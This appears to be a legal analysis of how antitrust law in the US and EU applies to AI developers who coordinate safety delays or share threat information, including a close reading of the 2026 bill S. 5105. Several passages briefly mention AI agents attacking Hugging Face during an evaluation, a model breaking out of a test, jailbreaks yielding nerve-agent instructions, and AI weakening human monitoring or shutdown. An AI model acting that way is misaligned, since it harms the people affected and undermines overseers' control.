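The 2015 act may not cover every warning about model copying. Just Security reports that Chinese developers used deception to access US models and train their own on the answers. The act should cover warnings about a copier who breaks into other customers' accounts, since this looks much like ordinary hacking. But a copier who opens an account, pays for it and breaks the rule against training on the answers may only have breached a contract, and the act's definition of a threat excludes conduct that only violates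 consumer terms of service. Developers could argue that a business account is not a consumer account, but they would still have to show a threat to the security of the system or its information.

Even a valid warning could create antitrust risk if it resembled a customer list, which section 1507(e) does not allow companies to exchange. Developers would be safer limiting the warning to suspicious accounts and the technical evidence against them. They could jointly develop better methods of detecting copying under the Research Act. But an agreement to close the suspects' accounts would restrict whom each developer serves, which the Research Act does not cover, and the 2015 act does not permit boycotts.

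A developer might argue that delaying a model with strong hacking abilities is "assistance" in preventing cyberattacks. This is a weak argument for a mutual promise to withhold products, especially since the 2015 act does not let competitors exchange future competitive plans. Developers who want to agree on a delay therefore need a new law or an amendment to one of these two statutes.

### Proposals to amend the two statutes

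Felstead proposes that Congress let the Research Act cover limits on output when developers can show that the limits reduce a risk. The developers would have to agree on the limits through a "transparent, time-limited, and reviewable process". The exception would apply only after specific events, such as the discovery of a dangerous new ability in a model.

The amendment would guarantee that a delay is judged under the rule of reason, but it would not make the delay lawful. Just Security notes that public safety justifications "do not fare well" under that rule. In the example above, developers who filed a notice and then lost would owe $120 million instead of $360 million, but they would still lack the assurance they want. To protect them further, Congress would have to tell courts to count a reduction in catastrophic risk as a benefit.

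The Research Act also has no procedure for the review that Felstead wants. The agencies publish a general description of the venture and do not decide whether it is justified, so someone would have to judge whether a model was dangerous enough to trigger the exception and when the delay should end. That review would matter more than review of ordinary research, because a limit on output can do the most harm when a few companies dominate the market. Felstead says the AI industry shows signs of concentration and that antitrust law is well suited to deal with them.

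He also proposes adding an express exemption for AI to the 2015 act or passing a separate law modeled on it. Either could remove the doubt about jailbreaks, and a few added definitions might be enough. Just Security favors a separate law. It argues that the original exemption greatly improved certainty, though it may not have changed much of what antitrust law allowed.

CISA 2015 offers less certainty because it has lapsed twice since September 2025. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026) says the lapses and short renewals make it difficult for companies to plan long-term sharing. An AI clause added to the act could expire with the rest of it because of a free speech dispute unrelated to AI safety. A separate law would avoid that problem, and bills proposing one in 2026 used wording from the 2015 act.

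## Agreements supervised or ordered by government

Unlike the Research Act and the 2015 cybersecurity act, section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which dates from the Korean War, might protect a coordinated delay without a new vote in Congress. It lets federal officials bring competitors together to write a voluntary agreement. The companies then have a defence if someone sues them for carrying it out. In return, officials run the talks, attend the meetings and can read the records. The FTC gives the example of an agreement to make ships available to the military in an emergency.

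### The steps in section 708

The section appears in the U.S. Code as 50 USC 4558. An agreement goes through six steps:

1. The President finds that the country may face "a direct threat to the national defense" or to the programs that prepare for it. He can delegate the later work to an official whom the Senate has confirmed. That official must consult the Attorney General and the FTC at least ten days before talking to companies, and needs the Attorney General's approval to start.
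2. The official publishes rules for developing and running agreements, again with the Attorney General's approval. The rules take effect at least 30 days after publication.
3. The official chairs the meetings at which the companies work out a text. The Attorney General and the FTC's chair attend or send delegates. The official announces each meeting at least seven days ahead, and outsiders may attend unless the subject is one that agencies can lawfully discuss in private, such as classified information. Someone takes a verbatim transcript.
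4. The official certifies that the agreement is necessary and sends a copy to Congress. The Attorney General, after consulting the FTC's chair, must find that no less anticompetitive agreement would reasonably achieve the purpose, and that the purpose could not reasonably be achieved without one. The finding goes in the Federal Register.
5. The companies carry out the agreement. A federal employee attends their meetings, and they keep minutes and other records for officials to inspect.
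6. The agreement expires after five years unless the official and the Attorney General repeat the fourth step. Either of them can change or end it at any time.

The first step can be quick. On 11 June 2026 President Trump found that limited capacity and fragile supply chains in the munitions industry might pose such a threat, and he delegated to the Secretary of War the power to make voluntary agreements. The document in the Federal Register (2026) is four paragraphs long. It did not by itself protect the munitions companies, because the Secretary still had to complete the other steps.

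The President can shorten the procedure after an event that damages or destroys critical infrastructure, such as a cyberattack on the power grid. If he personally determines that a particular agreement is necessary, the official can skip the ten-day consultation and publish some of the notices later.

The fourth step could be harder to satisfy for a mild plan than for a severe one. If five developers only want to share jailbreaks that already circulate, they can probably do so lawfully today, so the Attorney General would have trouble finding that they need an agreement. Developers who want to coordinate a delay clearly need one, but the Attorney General would still have to rule out less restrictive options, such as a shorter delay or outside testing with no delay.

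The participants must also be "reasonably representative" of their industry or the relevant part of it. A few frontier developers might satisfy that rule for an agreement about frontier models, but a startup that expected to develop one next year could fairly ask to participate.

### What the defence covers

The defence applies in civil and criminal cases under federal antitrust law and similar state laws. A company can therefore use it against the subscribers and state attorneys general who remain free to sue after a business review letter. The company must prove that it followed section 708 and the official's rules, that its conduct was within the scope of the approved agreement, and that the government "actively supervised" the agreement. The defence fails if the plaintiff shows that the company acted for the purpose of violating the antitrust laws.

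Suppose an approved agreement lets five developers hold back, for 90 days, any model that can break into a hospital's network unaided. If they also informally agree to delay a cheap coding model that has passed every test, a subscriber can sue over that delay, and the defence will not help because the approved agreement does not cover it. An agreement that committed its members only to "responsible pacing" would protect them poorly, since they could not easily prove that it covered any particular delay.

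The defence also covers the talks that lead to an agreement, before anyone has approved a text. Section 708 could therefore provide much of the protection for safety talks that Amodei asked for in September. But the President or his delegate has to initiate the agreement. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began talking on their own that summer, and a later presidential finding would not bring those talks under the defence.

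Section 708 also provides a defence against breach-of-contract claims, which could matter if a release is delayed. A developer that promised a customer access to a new model by a certain date can use this defence if it missed the date mainly because of something it did in an emergency to carry out an approved agreement. It must still do what it can to limit the customer's loss.

Officials can withdraw this protection as easily as they can withdraw a business review letter. If they end an agreement, the companies keep their defence only for what they did before it ended. A developer in the middle of a long delay would then have to decide quickly whether to release its model.

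### The pandemic agreement of 2020

The best recent example is an agreement for the pandemic response. On 27 March 2020 President Trump delegated his section 708 powers over the response to the secretaries of health and homeland security. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, led the work. It held a public meeting online in May, and the agreement took effect on 17 August.

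The members were manufacturers and distributors of medical supplies such as protective equipment, drugs and medical devices. The agreement let them plan production and distribution of these goods with the government, including which places would get scarce goods first. In December they adopted a detailed plan for protective equipment, and plans for other goods, including test kits and medical gases, followed in 2021.

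The main danger was that competitors would learn about each other's prices, stocks and customers, so the agreement restricted how members could share sensitive commercial information. Members would generally give it to FEMA, which, where it could, would combine it or remove identifying details before other members saw it. An AI agreement could handle test results the same way, though anonymity would again be hard to preserve among so few developers.

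The agreement's effect on supplies is hard to judge because its first detailed plan came about nine months into the emergency. *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) reports that some members of Congress doubted FEMA was equipped to use the Act's powers on its own. FEMA said it might not have had enough properly trained staff.

The Justice Department had cleared the five medical distributors' plan much faster that spring, but only with a business review letter. The stronger protection of a voluntary agreement took almost five months, even though FEMA already had rules for such agreements. If Amodei was right that dangerous swarms of AI agents might be less than a year away, officials would have to start work on an agreement well before they had proof of the danger.

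Staffing would be harder for AI than for masks. The federal employee attending the meetings would have to judge whether a test result justified holding back a model, and most people with that expertise work for the developers or hope to. If the official simply accepted the companies' explanations, the companies would also be in a weaker legal position, because they would have to prove active supervision in court.

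### Does AI safety count as national defense?

The Act's definition of national defense, which Congress has expanded over the years, includes military production, homeland security, and "critical infrastructure protection and restoration". Congress has also widened section 708 itself. Until 2009 the section was about preparedness programs and expanding supply, so a plan to withhold products would have fitted it badly. Congress replaced that wording with "national defense", although the section's title still refers to production capacity and supply.

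Developers would have a good argument for an agreement on models that can attack power stations or hospital networks, since the purpose would be to protect critical infrastructure. An agreement on models that help people make biological weapons could come under homeland security. An agreement on models that flatter users or invent facts would be harder to justify. A general slowdown falls in between, and its supporters would do best to tie each restriction to a specific threat.

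Presidents have interpreted the Act broadly before. Grabow (2026) argues in *The Defense Production Act* that administrations of both parties have used it to subsidize favored industries under an "ever-expanding definition of national defense". A 2023 order by President Biden, which Trump revoked in January 2025, used the Act to require reports from companies training the largest AI models. Nobody appears to have used section 708 for AI safety, so no court has considered whether it applies.

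A broad definition makes an AI agreement easier to approve and easier to misuse. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) describes $42 million for a gas pipeline supported by a Republican congressman in a close race, and up to $50 million for a power project in another Republican's district. That money came through a different part of the Act, with fewer checks than section 708. Still, an administration that used the Act to help its political allies might also show favoritism in choosing which AI companies to invite into an agreement. The public transcripts and the Attorney General's finding would make such favoritism easier to see but would not prevent it, since the Attorney General works for the same President.

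### Is the Act in force?

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act is in force and has no expiry date. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists it among the few provisions that the Act's expiry deadline does not affect. Most of the Act is temporary, and section 2004 of the stopgap bill (Senate Appropriations Committee text) moved its expiry from 30 September to 11 December 2026.

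A lapse could still cause trouble because the Act defines national defense in another section, which is not on that list. If that section expired while section 708 continued, a plaintiff might argue that officials no longer had a legal basis for treating AI safety as national defense. The argument is untested and may be weak, but most of the Act lapsed in October and November 2025, so a careful lawyer would want the definition in the agreement itself.

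H.R. 7688 would extend the temporary provisions to September 2031. A House committee approved the bill 41–0 in April 2026, but as of August it had no Senate companion. The bill would add public health emergencies to the definition of national defense and create a subcommittee to study technologies, including AI. That study would help officials judge a proposed agreement, but the bill would not expressly add AI safety to the definition.

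### When officials encourage an agreement informally

Developers might hope to avoid this procedure by getting encouragement from the White House. Oil companies raised a similar defense in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940). During the Depression, small refiners sold surplus gasoline so cheaply that prices collapsed. Large oil companies in the Midwest arranged to buy the surplus, with each taking responsibility for particular refiners. When the government prosecuted them for fixing prices, they said that federal officials had known about the buying and supported its aims.

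The Supreme Court upheld the convictions. It held that the companies had no immunity even if officials had "winked at" the programs. Congress had specified how to obtain immunity in the National Industrial Recovery Act of 1933, which let an industry get an antitrust exemption by having the President approve a code of conduct. The oil companies had not followed that procedure.

The same reasoning would apply to AI developers today, because Congress has specified a procedure in section 708 of the Defense Production Act. Under that section, the Act creates no antitrust immunity beyond the defence that the section itself provides. If a senior official told developers to "work something out", they would have evidence of good faith, which might make prosecution less likely, but they would have no defence if a subscriber sued.

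This matters for the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. Chen (2026) reports in *White House AI Accord Raises Monopoly Fears* that leaders from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI backed it. They pledged four layers of internal controls and independent audits, and left open the possibility that these commitments would become law. Chen mentions no antitrust protection, and no one has reported the steps that section 708 requires, such as a published finding by the Attorney General.

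The accord therefore appears to have the same legal status as any other public promise. The companies run little antitrust risk if each builds its own controls and hires its own auditor. But if they met to decide how long everyone should wait after a bad audit, the President's support for the accord would not protect them.

### Protection through a state government

A state can sometimes protect companies from federal antitrust law. In *Parker v. Brown* (1943), the Supreme Court allowed California to run a program that limited the sale of raisins, because Congress had not meant the Sherman Act to restrain the states themselves. In *California Retail Liquor Dealers Association v. Midcal Aluminum* (1980), the Court set two conditions for private companies to share this state-action immunity. The state must have clearly adopted a policy of replacing competition, and it must actively supervise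 what the companies do.

A California law that simply allowed developers to agree on delays would therefore fail. The legislature would have to make clear that it wanted to limit competition in this field, and a state official would have to review the limits the developers chose.

The defendant failed the second condition in *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015). Six of the eight members of the state's dental board were practicing dentists elected by other dentists. After dentists complained that beauty salons and kiosks were whitening teeth at lower prices, the board sent at least 47 letters ordering the sellers and others to stop. Nobody else in the state government reviewed the letters. The Supreme Court held that the board needed active supervision, even though it was a state agency, because people in the market controlled it.

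The Court said the supervisor must review the substance of a decision, not just the procedure, and must have the power to veto or change it. The supervisor must actually supervise, not merely have the power to do so, and cannot be active in the same market.

A state might set up a board to decide when frontier models are safe to release and fill it with experts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, who know the technology best. Under the *Dental Examiners* rule, a startup whose model the board blocked could sue unless an independent official had examined the decision. The state could avoid this problem by appointing a majority with no stake in the market, but it might struggle to find enough qualified people.

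Even a well-designed state program would protect developers only from federal antitrust law. Another state could still apply its own antitrust law, and Congress could override the program with a federal AI law that displaces state rules. Federal officials who want to supervise developers should also study the case, because Congress made active supervision a condition of the section 708 defence too. Courts might interpret the phrase differently there, but a company would be unwise to count on a looser standard.

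### A law that requires testing or delay

Congress could remove the need for a waiver by imposing the safety measures itself. Felstead calls this the cleanest solution, but in June 2026 he thought it was the least likely in the near term and saw no sign that such a law was imminent.

By November Amodei had published an outline of such a law, based on five principles. Developers would assess their models' risks, submit to tests and audits, and give embedded evaluators access. The law would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI systems designing their own successors without people) and govern the overall pace of frontier development. He called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that developers can build it safely.

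Developers need legislation more for some of these principles than for others. An agreement on common methods of risk assessment and testing would probably be lawful under the rule of reason. Each developer can invite evaluators in on its own, as Anthropic has begun to do. But if competitors agreed among themselves on a speed limit or a pace of development, they would be coordinating a delay and taking on all the legal risk that carries. Congress can impose the same limits without making developers parties to a conspiracy.

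A statute has other advantages over a waiver. It binds a developer that refuses to join a voluntary agreement, who may be the one the others worry about most. The government enforces it, so competitors do not have to watch and punish each other. Lawmakers have to defend the restrictions in public. Companies can lobby for the law together, since the Noerr-Pennington doctrine generally protects joint lobbying from antitrust liability.

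One objection to this route is that Congress may take years to pass a law, and a threshold that made sense at the start could be obsolete by then. Lawmakers could let a regulator update the thresholds, but the regulator would need the same scarce expertise as the official supervising a voluntary agreement. A US law also cannot stop a developer in China from training a model, although it can restrict what that developer sells in the United States.

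Opponents also worry about small companies. Chen argues that a large developer can absorb the cost of testing, audits and paperwork, while a new laboratory with 40 people cannot. The objection is serious because a law that keeps out competitors could do the same harm as a cartel and would be harder to challenge in court. But Congress can limit the burden on small developers by basing duties on company size, as California did in SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI that reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

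That remedy has a drawback, because a small company can also train a dangerous model. Congress could base the strictest rules on what a model can do and give small developers free testing. According to Chen, 26 state attorneys general from both parties have urged Congress to legislate on AI safety and transparency without shielding the leading companies from competition.

Such a law should specify the duty. If Congress told developers to "coordinate an appropriate pace", they would have to negotiate with each other and would again need a waiver. If it set a waiting period of 90 days, each developer could comply alone. But if the developers then agreed to wait 180 days, a subscriber could still sue over the extra 90 days.

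## The 2026 bills for an AI exemption

In July 2026, members of both parties in Congress proposed a law that would let developers of frontier models agree among themselves on a waiting period, which Congress has not set. Senators Adam Schiff (D-California) and Jim Banks (R-Indiana) introduced S. 5105, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, on 23 July. Representatives Bob Latta (R-Ohio) and George Whitesides (D-California) introduced its companion, H.R. 9914 (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), the same day. The Senate bill is nine pages long and leaves much for courts to settle.

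### The two protected activities

Section 3 of the bill lists two activities and, using the formula of the 2015 cybersecurity statute, provides that they do not violate any antitrust law.

The first is exchanging "information or assistance" about a covered AI security risk. Assistance includes software, hardware, data and staff, so one developer could lend another its engineers to test a dangerous model. As under the 2015 statute, companies would not need a contract or a notice. But the bill would also protect a warning about a jailbreak that produces nerve agent instructions, which the 2015 statute probably doesn't cover.

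The second is coordinated delay. Companies could "coordinate or enter into agreements" to reduce covered risks by delaying or limiting almost any stage of an AI system's life, from training to everyday use. Those stages include testing. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, so developers might want to agree not to run such tests with a live internet connection.

Most of the "safety conversations" for which Amodei wanted a waiver would fall under the first activity, but any resulting limit on the pace of development would have to fall under the second.

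### The six covered risks

Both activities must concern the potential for AI to do at least one of six things:

- fall into the hands of a foreign adversary through theft or copying, or be built or used by one, in a way that significantly threatens national security
- substantially help someone develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon
- disrupt critical infrastructure badly enough to affect security, public health or safety
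- substantially weaken people's ability to monitor, control or shut it down
- improve itself or other AI without human involvement, where this creates a substantial risk of any of the first four
- be open to unauthorized access that creates a substantial risk of any of the above or that benefits a foreign adversary

The adversaries are China, Russia, North Korea and Iran, as Just Security explains.

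Developers could not use the bill to agree on limits for models that flatter users or invent facts. They also could not use it against every company that copies their models. If a startup trained a chatbot on Claude's answers, Anthropic would have to show that the copying created a substantial risk of something on the list.

The bill covers the listed risks broadly. It sets no minimum probability, and a Chinese developer could potentially copy almost any frontier model, so a company could claim that delaying almost any release reduces a covered risk. A skeptical judge could rely on the notice requirement, which makes companies describe the "specific" risk. Amodei's proposed speed limit on AI that designs its own successors would fit the fifth item on the list, but an agreement based on a general feeling that AI is moving too fast would not fit any item.

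### What the companies must prove

Companies must act for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with a covered risk, but the definition allows an "insubstantial part" of the action to serve other purposes. Tax law applies a very similar test to charities, so a judge might look there for guidance. In *Better Business Bureau v. United States* (1945), the Supreme Court refused a tax exemption to an organization that campaigned against business fraud, because it also had a substantial commercial purpose that its educational work could not make up for.

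Developers could have trouble with this test even in the case the sponsors care about most. When US companies work together against Chinese copying, they protect national security, but they also protect their sales from a cheaper competitor. They would argue that the profit is only a side effect. A judge would probably accept that argument for a list of suspicious accounts, but might not if the companies' emails discussed lost revenue and never mentioned security.

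The companies must show it is more likely than not that they acted in good faith and exclusively for the purpose the bill specifies. The bill calls this an affirmative defence, so in court section 3 would work more like the defence in the Defense Production Act than the full exemption its opening suggests. Judges can seldom determine a company's purpose from the complaint alone, so plaintiffs would often get to read the companies' internal messages before a ruling on the defence. If the defence failed, the companies would face treble damages.

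The bill would have given the *Buist* defendants only limited help if it had been law in September. They could have defended several weeks of talks about test methods or incidents as the first activity. But if the plaintiffs proved an agreement to slow down, the companies could have defended it as the second activity only if they had notified the Justice Department beforehand.

A company that receives information or assistance must also use it for a security purpose and have "reasonable internal controls" that limit other uses. If OpenAI told Anthropic that an unreleased model had failed a test for hacking ability, Anthropic would have to keep the result from the staff who plan its own launches. That is manageable in a large company but difficult in a laboratory where the same ten people do everything, and a judge would probably consider a company's size when deciding what is reasonable.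 A recipient without proper controls would lose its own protection, but that would not affect the sender's.

### Notice, and who may read it

Before starting a coordinated delay, the companies must send the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division a written notice describing the risk and the scope of the restriction. The bill does not expressly require them to name the participants, say how long the delay will last or supply test results. A judge might decide that "scope" includes the participants and the length of the delay. If so, companies that delayed longer than the period stated in their notice would have a weak defence for the extra time.

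The companies do not need the department's approval or even a reply, so they could send the notice and stop a release the same day. Companies planning a large merger must usually give the agencies 30 days to examine it. The sponsors may have wanted speed, which matters if a model has just broken out of a test. But an official who thought the plan was a cartel would have to build a case after it had begun. The bill does not treat the department's silence as approval, so in a private lawsuit the notice would show only that the companies had met one condition.

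The timing is also unclear. The companies must submit the notice before "undertaking" the delay, which suggests they could negotiate and sign an agreement first. But under the Sherman Act the agreement itself can be the violation. A subscriber who sued between the signing and the notice could argue that the exemption had not yet taken effect, so careful lawyers would send the notice before anyone signed.

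Officials would have to keep the notice from the public, and it would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests, whereas the business review procedure is public. Customers might never learn why a product was late, and a startup might not know that its largest competitors had an agreement.

The secrecy clause allows information in the notice to be used "solely" for the section on injunctions, which may be stricter than the drafters intended. Read literally, this would stop developers from showing a judge their own notice in a private lawsuit, even though they need it to prove their defence. A court would more likely apply the limit only to the government, which could then use the notice to seek an injunction but not to prosecute. Plaintiffs might still obtain the developers' own copies, because exempting a document from public requests does not normally protect it in litigation.

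### How the bill differs from Latta's amendment

Five weeks before the bills appeared, Latta offered an earlier version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), apparently for the House's annual defense bill. Much of the wording is the same, but the two texts give officials different amounts of control.

| Question | Latta's amendment, 18 June | S. 5105, 23 July |
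|---|---|---|
| Who receives notice of a delay? | The Attorney General and the FTC | The head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division |
| Does the text expressly protect agreements? | No, only exchanges of information or assistance for "coordinating strategies" | Yes |
| Which officials may ask a court to stop the conduct? | The Attorney General or the FTC | The Attorney General |
| When may the court stop it? | When it violates antitrust law and either agency has determined that the companies are acting in bad faith or "unreasonably engaging in anticompetitive acts" | When it violates antitrust law and either the companies cannot prove good faith and exclusive purpose, or the Attorney General shows that the conduct will probably increase covered risks overall |

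Under Latta's wording, a plaintiff could argue that developers may discuss a delay but not agree to one. The developers would have a good reply, since the same clause requires notice of a "proposed coordinated delay" and would make little sense if the delay remained illegal. S. 5105 removes this doubt, but it may also weaken the rule on internal controls, which applies to companies that receive information or assistance. A company could conceivably join an agreement without receiving either, though in practice the members of a monitored delay would exchange test results.

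Latta's amendment would also have given officials more power to end the protection. If the Attorney General or the FTC determined that companies were harming competition unreasonably, the exemption would no longer have applied, even in the middle of a delay. The amendment did not limit this to the government's own cases, so subscribers could have used the determination in their lawsuits.

Under S. 5105, the Attorney General has to persuade a judge to end an agreement between developers. Suppose five US developers hold back models with strong hacking abilities for 90 days so that hospitals can repair their software. After a month, a Chinese developer releases a comparable model for anyone to download. The Attorney General could argue that the delay now makes hospitals less safe because it denies them the best tools for finding their own weaknesses. If the judge agreed, the developers would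 have to end the delay, but they would not owe damages for having tried it in good faith.

The Attorney General could not win on that ground by showing that the delay had cost customers a great deal of money, because the test counts only security risks. An expensive delay that made the country slightly safer would pass the test.

Schiff and Banks had filed an intermediate version on 13 July, printed in the Congressional Record (2026) as Senate amendment 6561. This version dropped the notice to the FTC but kept Latta's wording about "coordinating strategies". The express protection for agreements first appeared in the bills ten days later.

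### Price-fixing and boycotts

The sponsors' one-page summary, *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (Office of Senator Adam Schiff), lists price-fixing, market allocation, boycotts and monopolization among the conduct that stays illegal. In the bill itself, that list applies only to exchanging information and assistance, and the clause on delays has no such list.

The drafters may have left it out because a flat ban on boycotts could have cancelled the permission. A coordinated delay already restricts output, and developers who release a model only to trusted partners are jointly refusing everyone else. But the omission leaves room for agreements that have little to do with delay. Developers might set a minimum price for a model with hacking abilities and say that the price limits its "use", or divide customers between them and call this a limit on deployment.

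A boycott is the most likely of these to succeed in court. The bill protects limits on training "artificial intelligence" and doesn't restrict them to the participants' own models. Any two companies outside the federal government can take part. Three leading developers could ask a chip maker to stop supplying a fourth developer whose model had failed a safety test. They might be trying to prevent a disaster, but they would also be removing a competitor.

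The companies would argue that Congress deliberately left the boycott ban out of the second activity, since it included one for the first. The excluded developer would answer that courts read antitrust exemptions narrowly, a rule the Supreme Court applied to insurers in *Group Life & Health Insurance v. Royal Drug* (1979). On a narrow reading, "otherwise limiting" covers only steps that, like a delay, companies take with their own products. A judge could rule either way on the boycott, but would probably reject the minimum price under either reading because it raises the companies' income and so fails the exclusive-purpose test.

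### No end date

The bill puts no limit on how long a delay can last. A court could not add one, but it could ask whether the companies still had the purpose the bill requires. If they paused because a model helped people make pathogens, and an outside tester confirmed in March that they had fixed the problem, they would struggle to explain why they were still waiting in June. The burden of proof helps the plaintiff here. But if the tests remain inconclusive, as they often do, developers could truthfully keep saying that they are not yet sure, and the delay could continue for years.

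The exemption itself has no sunset clause either. Developers would avoid the uncertainty that the 2015 statute caused when it lapsed twice, but Congress would have to pass another law to repeal the exemption if it worked badly. Companies that benefited from it would have reason to lobby against that.

### Lawsuits under state law

Whether the exemption stops state antitrust suits depends on a definition, borrowed from the 2015 statute, that includes state antitrust laws only to the extent that they are consistent with federal law. If a state's law forbids a delay that Congress has exempted, the state attorney general could argue that the law is inconsistent with federal law and therefore outside the definition. The exemption applies only to laws inside the definition, so on this argument it would not block the state's suit. It would protect developers only from state laws that are consistent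 with federal law.

S. 5105 adds a sentence, found in neither earlier version, that treats these laws as consistent "to the extent they do not conflict". A judge could reason that a company can obey both laws by not delaying anything, so they do not conflict and the exemption blocks the state suit. This is probably the better reading, because the added sentence would otherwise have little effect.

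But another judge could find a conflict whenever a state forbids what Congress permits. The developers would then argue that the federal law overrides the state law even without a clause saying so. The state would reply that the 2015 statute has such a clause and that the drafters of this bill did not copy it. It could add that the Supreme Court has let states go further than Congress in antitrust law. In *California v. ARC America* (1989), the Court allowed states to give damages to indirect buyers who could not recover them under federal law.

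### The sponsors' case

The sponsors presented the bill mainly as a defence against Chinese copying. According to Schiff's office, Anthropic caught Chinese laboratories using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. That is an average of roughly 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach in a few weeks. A company may therefore have trouble telling an account used for copying from a legitimate customer's, and knowing that a competitor had seen the same pattern would help. OpenAI and Google have published similar reports, and the White House accused China of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns".

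Supporters also point to America's shrinking lead. Just Security cites testimony by Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum that US models were once 12 to 18 months ahead of foreign ones, and that copying has helped reduce this lead to 4 to 6 months. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, said the Chinese company Moonshot AI copied Anthropic's Fable model while developing Kimi K3. The Forum's existing arrangements don't cover SpaceXAI or smaller developers, which are not members.

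These figures support the first activity well but the second less, because they do not show how much a delay would slow the copying, and developers can already close suspicious accounts individually. The case for the second depends instead on Just Security's argument that limited releases and longer government testing work poorly unless competitors adopt them together.

The Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026) quotes Banks calling the exemption "narrowly tailored", and its list of key provisions omits the clause on delaying or limiting AI. The Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026) does describe delays to the deployment of "high-risk AI models", though the bill has no high-risk category and also covers training. Schiff's release also names bodies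 through which companies could coordinate, including the Frontier Model Forum and two federal AI centers, but the bill does not require companies to use them.

The bill had an unusually wide range of supporters. Six Republicans and three Democrats sponsored it in the House. Google endorsed it, as did the Future of Life Institute, which called for the 2023 pause, and the America First Policy Institute, a group close to President Trump. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group, said that once the companies can coordinate without legal risk, "they lose the excuse for staying silent", an argument that should also appeal to people who distrust the companies.

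### Objections in Congress

The best-known objections came on 15 September, three days after Amodei's essay. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, called it "lunacy" for AI executives to warn of destroying the world while asking for help locking in a monopoly. "If you're about to destroy the world, how about, don't," he said, according to a Politico report reposted in Mark's *Smackdown for AI companies seeking ‘antitrust exemption’* (2026). Hawley, who had ruled out an exemption for such powerful companies, asked whether "three or four of them" would use it to "collude together".

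Both senators were responding to the companies' requests, and neither appears to have discussed the wording of S. 5105. Cruz is right that a company can stop alone without an exemption. The usual answer is that its competitors would carry on. That explains why a company might not want to stop alone, but it is hard to reconcile with a claim that the product could kill everyone. Hawley's fear of collusion applies mainly to the delay clause, which lacks the ban on price-fixing and boycotts.

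Their opposition matters more than two votes because they spoke as members of the Senate Judiciary Committee, which is responsible for the bill. Supporters also cannot dismiss them as opponents of all AI regulation, because Hawley was then pressing for a vote on his own AI bill with Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

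Congress was not passing other AI safety laws either. In September, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). At the end of the month, House Speaker Mike Johnson promised "steady hands" but no legislation (Roll Call, *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House*, 2026).

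An exemption for information sharing would be more likely to pass in a separate bill. In April the administration promised to help companies coordinate against distillation, but it later objected to a broad exemption for a slowdown. The sponsors put both activities in one bill, which gave opponents of the slowdown a reason to block information sharing too.

### The defense bill and the status of each version

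Supporters tried to attach the exemption to the annual defense bill because Congress passes one every year. After Latta offered his amendment in June, Schiff and Banks filed theirs to the Senate's defense bill, S. 4784. The Senate ordered their amendment to "lie on the table", which left it on file, neither adopted nor rejected, for a senator to call up later.

*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported in September that senators "had secured" a narrow exemption in the defense legislation earlier in the year. The formal record contains only the filed amendment, so the senators had probably won an informal promise to include it. One possible route was the manager's amendment, a package of changes that a bill's leaders put together before a vote. A news report reposted by the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026) on 15 July said that this package would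 include three bills on AI chips, but that the fate of the Senate's defense bill was still uncertain.

The promise, if there was one, did not produce a law. By mid-October the full House had passed its defense bill, but only the Armed Services Committee had passed the Senate's version, according to Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*. The separate Senate bill had been referred to committee, according to PolicySoup's *S. 5105 (119th)* (2026). As of late August, a committee referral was also the last action listed for the separate House bill in FastDemocracy's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026).

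| Version | Date in 2026 | Last reported step |
|---|---|---|
| Latta's amendment | 18 June | Latta offered it; no vote reported |
| Senate amendment 6561 | 13 July | On file in the Senate; no vote reported |
| S. 5105 | 23 July | With the Senate Judiciary Committee |
| H.R. 9914 | 23 July | With the House Judiciary Committee |

None of the four was law in early December 2026, and there were no reports that a final defense bill included the exemption. Any version that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will expire, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

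## Clearance outside the United States

Any of the 2026 bills in Congress, if passed, would protect developers only from US law. Developers could not easily confine a delay to the United States. They train one model for all markets, so an agreement to stop training affects customers everywhere. If they agreed only to withhold a finished model from Americans, an attacker could still rent it in Germany. A worldwide delay would therefore need clearance in several jurisdictions. Amodei asked only Washington for a waiver, and his September essay does not mention Europe, as Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*.

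### The European ban

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union is the EU's counterpart to section 1 of the Sherman Act. Article 101(1) bans agreements between companies that may affect trade between member states and have the object or effect of restricting competition. The treaty's examples include agreements that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment". A promise not to train a larger model closely fits those words, which the European Commission has applied to carmakers that agreed to limit their emissions technology.

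The Commission, which enforces the ban along with national authorities and courts, can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. Injured customers can recover their full loss with interest, but not treble damages. An unlawful agreement is also void, so if one developer ended a pause early, the others could not sue it for breach of contract.

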